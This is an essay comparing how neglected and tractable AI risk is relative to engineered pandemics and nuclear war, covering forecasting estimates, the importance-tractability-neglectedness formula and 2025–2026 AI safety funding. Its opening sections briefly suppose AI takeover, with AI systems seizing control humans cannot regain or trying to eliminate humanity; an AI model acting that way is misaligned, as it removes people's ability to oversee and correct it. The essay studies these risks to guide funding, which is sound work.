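# How neglected and how tractable AI risk is, compared with biological and nuclear risk

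## The three risks and the claim in dispute

Artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are the three human-made risks that people who study global catastrophe compare most often. By some accounts, each could kill a large part of humanity or destroy its prospects. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories left open which of the three risks most deserves an additional dollar or career.

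Many people favor work on AI risk because it gets so few resources relative to the danger. Others prefer work on biological risk or nuclear policy, because they think it is more likely to succeed or because AI is no longer as short of money as it was. These views rely on a few risk estimates, which depend a good deal on how one defines each danger and "catastrophe".

### The three dangers

"AI risk" covers both AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not many people die. In catastrophic misuse, people stay in charge and use AI to cause great harm, such as by designing a pathogen or disabling a country's critical infrastructure. AI safety is the technical and policy work meant to prevent both.

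A worst-case pandemic is an outbreak, probably engineered, that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization. It would be far deadlier than Covid-19, which killed well under one per cent of the world's population. Sceptics doubt that anyone would want a pandemic weapon, since nobody could limit its spread to chosen targets. The usual reply is that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone would not care about limiting its spread.

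Large-scale nuclear war would kill through blast, fire and fallout, and possibly through hunger. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Nobody has been able to test the models that predict it. Some forecasters think a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubt that even a global one would.

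The categories also overlap. If an AI invents a biological weapon and an army uses it in a world war, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counts that under all three categories.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. This distinction changes which risk ranks highest.

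The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows most clearly that the ranking of AI and nuclear risk can depend on whether forecasters are asked about catastrophe or extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people today, within five years. They defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. According to Rose Hadshar's account of the results, written with the institute, the median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, twice the figure of about 2% for AI. For extinction, the median was 0.38% for AI, about five times the 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

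In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, forecasters point out that a war between great powers would fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. An AI trying to eliminate humanity would not spare those places, though some participants thought it would have little incentive to spend resources hunting down the last survivors.

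People disagree about whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe that left only a few survivors. Much of the discussion of Rockwell's (2023) *Nuclear safety/security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post asking why donors did not give nuclear risk more attention, was about this question. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and much of the literature on ranking these risks comes from it.) Nathan Young argued that if even 1,000 to 10,000 people lived, the long-term future would probably be fine. Denkenberger, who works on nuclear risk, replied that so small a population might take a hundred thousand years to grow back, long enough for a supervolcano to erupt in the meantime. He added that the Industrial Revolution happened only once and drew on fossil fuels that survivors would find depleted. If Denkenberger is right,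 a good part of the nuclear catastrophe figure should count as existential risk, whereas Young's view implies that almost none of it should.

An AI takeover that left humanity alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The tournament's extinction question excludes that outcome, so the forecasts probably understate AI's share of existential risk.

The estimates change again when the threshold is lower. Samotsvety gave a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. Experts in a University of Queensland study (2026) judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe if nobody acts over the next five years, where catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.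 These estimates may be reasonable, but they cannot be compared directly with estimates of extinction because they are for different outcomes.

### Why donors ask about the next dollar

If two dangers are equally likely and equally bad, but ten thousand people work on one and fifty on the other, the next recruit will probably find important jobs that nobody has taken up in the smaller field, and will more often duplicate a colleague's work in the larger one. The same reasoning applies to donations. The marginal value of a dollar is the difference that one more dollar makes, and it can be small even for an enormous danger, either because others have already funded the best work or because no known approach would help.

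This reasoning uses three quantities. Importance, or scale, is how much good would come from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem one expects to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, and so how large a proportional increase one more dollar makes. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the marginal value of another dollar.

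The tournament happened to test whether people distinguish the size of a risk from the value of spending more on it. Its organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. They also asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophe. On the first two questions, AI received the largest share from both experts and superforecasters. On the $50 billion question, in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin but should still get less in total than nuclear risk, which is a coherent view. However, it dates from 2022, and judgements about which risks are underfunded go out of date faster than judgements about which are dangerous.

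### The estimates

The most quoted figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. The table compares them with the tournament's medians. In the table, "experts" means specialists in the danger concerned. Hadshar reports Ord's estimates and the figures for AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the figures for nuclear weapons, and Williams reports those for engineered pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

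Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts, polled in May and June 2026, under two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly up to 2030. In the other, it comes to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

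| Source and date of estimate | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% |
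| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | not asked | not asked | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow AI progress), 10% (rapid) | not asked | not asked |

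All of these estimates are judgements, because there is no series of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces a passage in which Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as objective and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. Even that claim may be too strong, since the highest and lowest estimates in the top three rows differ by a factor of about 7 for nuclear weapons, 26 for AI and 330 for engineered pathogens. Ord's broader definition and extra twenty years explain part of the gap, but the tournament's own experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of a hundred on engineered pathogens with the same definition and date.

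Estimates also differ on whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater risk. Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated nuclear war about seven times as high as engineered pandemics. Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biology the least likely of the three to cause extinction, but this does not fit the specialists' medians, which were 1% from the biologists and 0.55% from the nuclear experts. Those medians come from only seven biologists and thirteen nuclear experts. The organizers also put the biological questions in a separate survey without discussion, because they feared that participants might write down dangerous ideas.

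The nuclear column has an oddity too. In 2024, superforecasters gave a 1% chance to a nuclear event that kills 10 million people before 2045. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance to one that kills some eighty times as many by 2050. The lower threshold should be more likely to be met, and five extra years do not explain the difference. The two samples were not the same, and perhaps opinion shifted in between, but the forecasts are plainly not precise if the second digit depends on who took part.

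Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed their forecasts much over four months of argument, even with money on offer for persuasive reasoning. The sample was also skewed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Commenters there also discussed a parallel survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave extinction risks about a million times lower. The answer format probably affects specialists less, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

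Newer estimates of AI risk are not obviously much higher than the tournament's, even though it closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 2026 panel's 2% and 10% span almost the same range as the estimates of the superforecasters and AI experts in 2022. The new survey also shows how much experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow.

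### The positions

The case for putting AI first relies on the high estimates, which make its risk at least as large as the other two, and on the claim that the field working on it is young and small. The tournament's marginal allocations support this case, though the caveat about their date applies. Even Denkenberger, who argued for more nuclear work, agreed that AI safety should receive more money in total.

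Some people who accept that AI is the larger risk still advise recruits to work on biosecurity. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but advised many generalists to consider moving to biosecurity, which she thought was more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. On her numbers the risk from AI is 7 to 30 times larger, so her advice depends on biosecurity having a large practical advantage. It is also meant for people with general skills, and may not apply to a machine-learning researcher or to a foundation deciding what to fund. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* also favors work on biosecurity, but argues that the field has funding and a plan and lacks people to carry it out.

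Several participants in Rockwell's discussion said that private funders had withdrawn from nuclear security and that good projects were going without money, although the field looks crowded because governments and universities have studied nuclear war since the early Cold War. Denkenberger makes the narrower claim that preparing to feed people through a nuclear winter is more neglected than AI safety, even if nuclear policy as a whole is not. A speaker for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has gone further, calling the prevention of nuclear catastrophe important, neglected for decades and "eminently tractable", the same terms people use to argue for work on AI risk.

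Some sceptics think the whole comparison is too imprecise to guide anyone. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events, and an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred does not become more reliable when multiplied by guesses about neglectedness and tractability. *Critical review of The Precipice*, which disputes Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, argues instead that the exact probabilities are worth debating, even among people who already agree that both dangers deserve more attention. The sceptics' case seems stronger for biology and nuclear war, whose order changes with the forecaster, than for AI, which comes first in all three of the existential and extinction rows. But Ord and the tournament's experts rate the risk from AI only three times as high as that from engineered pathogens, and a modest difference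 in neglectedness or tractability could cancel that lead.

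## How the formula ranks problems

To multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, one has to express each as a ratio. The foundation Coefficient Giving devised the framework, and a quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, an article by an organization that gives career advice. The ratios are:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
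- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentage of the problem solved, which appears in the first two, and the percentage increase in resources, which appears in the last two. The result is the good done per extra dollar, or the marginal value of a dollar. Anyone comparing careers can use a year of work instead of a dollar.

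*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 critique, objects that terms which cancel add no information, so one might as well multiply and divide by any unrelated number. The formula does hold by definition, so it cannot show on its own that neglected problems are better to work on. But people may find the three factors easier to estimate than their product. Hardly anyone can estimate how much $1,000 reduces the risk of nuclear war, but people in the field can say roughly how much the field spends and can debate what it would achieve with twice as much. The formula is unnecessary when someone can directly estimate what a project will achieve for its cost.

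### What tractability measures

In the discussion under Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), a reader gave tractability an exact form:

Tractability = u′(R) × R ÷ u_total

Here R is the amount already invested in the problem, and u(r) is how much better the world is with r invested than with nothing. A complete solution is worth u_total. The slope of u at R, u′(R), is the good that one more dollar does.

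The next dollar does u′(R) of good, so it solves a share u′(R) ÷ u_total of the problem. It also raises total resources, R, by a fraction 1/R. Dividing the share by that fraction gives tractability, R × u′(R) ÷ u_total. Importance is u_total and neglectedness is 1/R, so the product of all three is u′(R).

Because R appears in the expression, tractability will generally change as a field grows. It stays constant only if the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so that a dollar does a tenth as much good once the field has ten times the money. Returns are then logarithmic, and each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that the three ratios involve no assumption about returns, but treating importance and tractability as constants means assuming logarithmic returns.

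The formula also fails when R is zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Why each doubling might solve the same share

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing in 2014 for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, derived logarithmic returns to spending on a problem from uncertainty about how hard it is. He assumes that spending some amount D, the problem's difficulty, solves it completely and that spending any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. He therefore spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the smallest plausible difficulty, x, to the largest, y. D is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion.

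Under this assumption, the chance of having solved the problem after spending z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling z adds ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x) to the chance, whatever z was. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is the derivative, 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Multiplying by the value of a solution gives the marginal value of a dollar, with 1/z as neglectedness and 1/ln(y/x) as tractability. If x is $10 million and y is $10 billion, ln(y/x) is about 6.9 and each doubling adds about 10 percentage points.

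Nobody's beliefs are really spread this evenly, and Cotton-Barratt offers the even spread only as an approximation. In his illustration, it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

A similar result holds for a whole field made up of many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each batch of problems takes about ten times the resources of the one before and yields roughly the same benefit. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because progress then comes in a single jump.

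Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that newly approved drugs in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady pace while spending on finding them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though he grants that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in young fields it grew with the square root. With square-root returns, a field with a twentieth of another's money would have a marginal value about 4.5 times as high, other things being equal, rather than the 20 times that logarithmic returns imply. Neglectedness would therefore count for less in a young field, and many people consider AI safety to be one. As Cotton-Barratt acknowledges,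 though, the number of eminent contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

### A worked example

Two invented problems show how the formula can favor the smaller one.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (good from a full solution) | 100 units | 10 units |
| Current spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Share solved per doubling | 10% | 10% |
| Good from doubling the spending | 10 units | 1 unit |
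| Good from an extra $1 million | 0.14 units | 0.26 units |

An extra $1 million does nearly twice as much good in B as in A, although A is ten times as important. It raises A's spending by 1%, or 0.0144 of a doubling, which yields about 0.14 units of good at 10 units per doubling. It raises B's spending by 20%, or 0.263 of a doubling, which yields about 0.26 units at 1 unit per doubling.

For a quick comparison, one can multiply importance by tractability and divide by spending, which gives 0.1 units per million dollars for A and 0.2 for B. Both figures are a little low, because when spending doubles, the first dollars added do more good than the last, but B still ranks above A.

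B's advantage shrinks as its funding grows. Once B has $10 million, its next dollar does as much good as A's. A fixed budget does the most good when moving a dollar from one problem to another would not do more good. Importance × tractability ÷ spending must then be equal for every problem, so spending should be proportional to importance × tractability. A is ten times as important as B and equally tractable, so it should get ten times as much money. The best split of their combined $105 million is about $95.5 million for A and $9.5 million for B.

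So most of the total spending should go to A, but the next dollar should go to B. The tournament's superforecasters saw roughly this pattern in nuclear risk and AI. The splitting rule applies to everyone's combined spending, so a donor with $1 million should give all of it to B rather than divide it ten to one between A and B.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt reached the same proportions by asking when a sole funder should stop investing in a problem and earn interest instead. The best total to spend is the problem's tractability times the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, divided by the interest rate. With interest at 3% and a tractability of 1/15, the funder should by now have spent about twice that benefit.

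### How widely tractability varies

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, so it would help if it varied little between problems. 80,000 Hours' scale covers a 10,000-fold range, from problems where doubling the resources would solve 0.01% of the problem to those where it would solve all of it. Kwa argues that if returns are logarithmic, most problems worth analyzing fall within about a 100-fold range.

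Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He expects that with a thousand times the present effort, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare, at least among problems that are also large and neglected.

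Kwa is arguing against a common defense of smaller causes. In Kwa's example, Amy thinks one cause is 300 times larger than another. Bernard agrees but says the larger cause might be 100 times less tractable, so it should get only three times the money. Kwa took the factor of 300 from the gap between Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war and the roughly 30% that many alignment researchers gave for AI. If Kwa is right, Bernard has to explain why the smaller cause would be near the top of the tractability range and the larger one near the bottom. Even on Ord's own figures for both risks, the gap is a factor of 100, so if the two fields had equal funding, favoring nuclear work over AI would require a tractability difference as large as Kwa's whole range.

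Cotton-Barratt's model leads to much the same conclusion. It defines tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending has grown from z to y. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of errors in estimating difficulty. In his example, nuclear fusion, he assumes that the field spends $5 billion a year, that success would bring $1,000 billion of benefit a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. These rough inputs give $22 of benefit per dollar. If the 50% chance required 10,000 times the spending instead, the benefit would fall only to about $11 per dollar.

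One of Kwa's readers asked why tractability could not vary as much as cost-effectiveness does. By definition it can. If two problems are equally important and the next dollar does equal good in both, but one has received a thousandth of the money, its tractability must be a thousandth of the other's. Kwa replied that the range comes from not knowing how difficult problems are, and that learning more about a problem can put its tractability far outside that range. Another exchange was about a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. Kwa's side thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. The other side replied that a student who had tried every known method and could learn no new ones might reasonably put the chance lower. If a field's researchers are still learning useful things, the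 field is more like the first student than the second.

### Where returns are not logarithmic

For some problems, each dollar buys the same amount of progress. Kwa's example is clearing a heap of trash from a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed (a reader objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard). If the whole job costs $1 billion and people have spent $1 million, doubling the spending solves 0.1% of the problem. The measured tractability is then a hundred times below Kwa's baseline, even though the next dollar is as useful as any other. In such cases Kwa drops neglectedness and multiplies importance by the share of the problem that each dollar solves.

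Other problems have a known minimum cost. When Covid-19 emerged, as one of Kwa's readers pointed out, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Yet increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, because a programme that small could not supply billions of people, whereas an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance. Small early sums can still be valuable if they attract larger ones, but here much larger sums were coming anyway.

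*Against neglectedness* raises a related objection about problems that yield almost nothing until the work is complete, such as eradicating a disease or making AI reliably safe. If the total work needed is fixed, every hour contributes equally to the result, even if earlier workers took the easy parts. This is persuasive if people know that the work will be finished. But Cotton-Barratt's derivation also concerns an all-or-nothing problem, and it gives diminishing returns because nobody knows how much work is needed. The disagreement therefore depends on how much people know about the total difficulty.

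The benefit of extra effort also depends on how wide that uncertainty is. If the plausible difficulties span a factor of 100 and current effort lies within that range, doubling the effort adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success, but only about 5 if they span a factor of a million. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns people working on AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, against reasoning as if the problem were almost solved and their own work would finish it. The work may still be worthwhile with a small chance of making the difference, because so much depends on the outcome.

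The same essay shows that multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are related. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is actually worth about 50 cents, because the large prize comes only with the impossible puzzle. The same could be true of AI risk if safety research is least likely to work in the futures where AI is most dangerous.

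Some problems, such as building a perpetual motion machine, are impossible to solve, so research on them is wasted. Others may be solvable in principle, but nobody knows where to begin. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. A commenter on Kwa's post said the same might apply to AI risk, reporting that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, saw no promising approach to the core problem. If the institute is right, AI safety's tractability could be very low, below Kwa's range. Many others in the field would dispute the institute's view, and the formula cannot show who is right.

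Extreme neglect can be a sign that a problem is hard to work on. A reader who had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors could not find any organization to fund. The same reader imagined an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China that could not be carried out because of rules on foreign funding. In both cases spending is low because there is little capacity to use more money, and a donor would be wrong to infer that gains are easy. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is encouraging only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations. The worry is greater for small specialties, such as feeding people through a nuclear winter, than for AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear security as a whole, which all have established organizations.

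### Partial solutions and movable boundaries

People usually estimate the importance of a whole problem but fund a particular approach, which may be able to solve only part of it. Better early-warning systems might prevent a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, but they would do little about one that a government starts on purpose. If false alarms made up a quarter of the risk, early warning could remove at most that quarter, however much funding it received. A donor who assumes that each doubling of funding removes 10% of the entire risk, when it removes 10% of that quarter, would overrate the work fourfold. Similarly, research that makes an AI system follow its user's instructions does not stop a malicious user from giving it harmful ones. The simplest correction is to base importance only on the part of the problem that the approach could solve with unlimited funding.

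Redrawing a problem's boundaries can also raise its score even when the work stays the same. Suppose preventing AI takeover has an importance of 100, and someone broadens the cause to ensuring that the entire long-term future goes well, with an importance of 100,000. Total spending barely changes, because hardly anyone works on the added parts. If the next dollar still pays for the same research, it solves a thousandth as large a share of the broader problem, so its true marginal value is unchanged. But someone relying on Kwa's range would reduce tractability by a factor of 100 at most, making the cause appear at least ten times better. A similar error occurs when an estimate uses the importance of a broad problem but counts spending only in a narrow field.

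Redefining a problem doesn't change the formula's result as long as every factor changes to match. One of Kwa's readers observed that people seldom describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. They define the problem as the part that remains. This makes a full solution less important but raises the share of the problem that each dollar solves, so the product of the factors stays the same.

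Defining a problem narrowly can also raise its rank. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing all of one field with the most promising part of another, such as all of nuclear security with the best branch of AI safety, would favor the narrower one for the same reason. Donors can guard against this by asking which organization would get the next dollar and what it would do with it, since the answer does not depend on how broadly they define the cause.

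## Money and people working on AI risk

Estimating how neglected AI risk is requires deciding which spending counts as work on the problem. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated this spending at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. It is now well over a billion dollars, and much of the growth has come since 2024. Donations are fairly easy to trace. Government budgets are harder to convert to annual figures, and estimates of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams are mostly guesswork.

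### Donors

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grants platform Manifund updates regularly, lists thirteen funders of AI safety. As of 1 November 2026, the amounts it listed added up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its plans for the year |
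| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from a June statement about $130 million in grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Fundraising target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grant recommendations from September |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
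| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | €50 million spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations up to November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Guess from its predecessor's remaining money |
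| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so an error in its row would affect the totals more than an error in any other. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them), up from $168 million in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million, up from $46 million, for technical safety alone. The figures seem to differ mostly because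 they cover different categories of work. The public lists are also incomplete, since they show 189 AI grants for 2025 while the letter counts more than 200 in technical safety.

In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone in 2026, including $352 million in August, and gave a separate figure for biosecurity. The row's figure of $1 billion is therefore about right. For much of the year it was unclear what that sum covered, because the foundation's recruitment page gave it for AI and biosecurity together, and the bulletin's profile of the foundation still describes it as money for catastrophic risks. The public lists show less than a third of the money. They omit the foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research.

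Many of these commitments pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which helps new people enter the field, has $50 million for two years. The three grants total $188 million, or only about $83 million a year. If the rest of the 2026 money is spread over similar periods, the field will spend less than half of it in the first year.

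Some funders also give to one another, so the bulletin counts part of the money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes small grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Manifund argues that this barely affects the total. That appears correct, because deleting the rows for BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund would remove $68 million, less than 4% of the 2026 sum.

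The forecasts are a bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its "AI resilience" grants by November. That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the $250 million would go to AI safety in the usual sense. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million includes spending on animal welfare. Astralis hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026 but doesn't plan to give that much until 2027.

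A more cautious estimate for 2026 would use $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August, and $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the estimate in Manifund's own grants database. It would also keep Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels. The total then falls to about $1.5 billion, still more than two and a half times the 2025 figure.

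The thirteen rows also leave out some donors. Manifund's database includes more than 800 funders, most of them presumably small. The bulletin mentions two donors that it does not count: the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

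### Governments and universities

Governments usually announce a programme's total funding over several years, and none of the sums below is an annual budget. In 2023 the UK promised £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. The UK's research agency ARIA has put about $74 million into a programme on AI with provable safety guarantees. Canada has allotted about $36 million to AI safety and Australia about $20 million.

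Some of the money that governments distribute comes from outside donors. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, reports over £27 million for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which covers some 60 research projects. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also back the project, so part of its funding already appears in the donors' rows.

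Staff numbers give a rough idea of annual government spending. According to a count from September 2025, about 75 people work on AI safety at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At $300,000 per person, including computing, they would cost about $40 million a year. Adding the Alignment Project and a year's share of the other programmes brings the total to perhaps $100 million, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The institutes may also have trouble spending their funding. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) that the institutes have struggled to keep staff.

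The count already includes most university research, because the same donors and governments pay for much of it. Other academic funding for AI safety in 2023 was perhaps $11 million, nearly all of it from one programme of the US National Science Foundation. Plausible estimates for a normal year ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether they included researchers who study related subjects, such as the robustness of machine learning, but don't see their work as addressing catastrophic risk. AI Forge, a newer joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, offers US universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

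### Safety teams inside AI companies

Around 2023, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together probably cost about $32 million a year. That estimate comes from multiplying guesses about team size by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover overheads. Team sizes and salaries have both risen since, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

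The September 2025 count includes about 110 people in safety and governance teams at the large AI companies. At $600,000 each, near the top of the earlier estimate's range, they would cost $66 million a year. That total is probably too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, suggests that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's letter that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. At $2 million each, 300 people would cost $600 million a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025. Experiments on the largest models also need a lot of computing power, which neither estimate properly includes.

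Even with full access to the companies' accounts, it would be hard to measure how much they spend on reducing catastrophic risk, because the same work can also make a product more reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method has roots in safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for, and it is now standard across the industry. By one keyword count, papers about it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. If all of that work counts as AI safety, the field is far less neglected than the donors' figures suggest.

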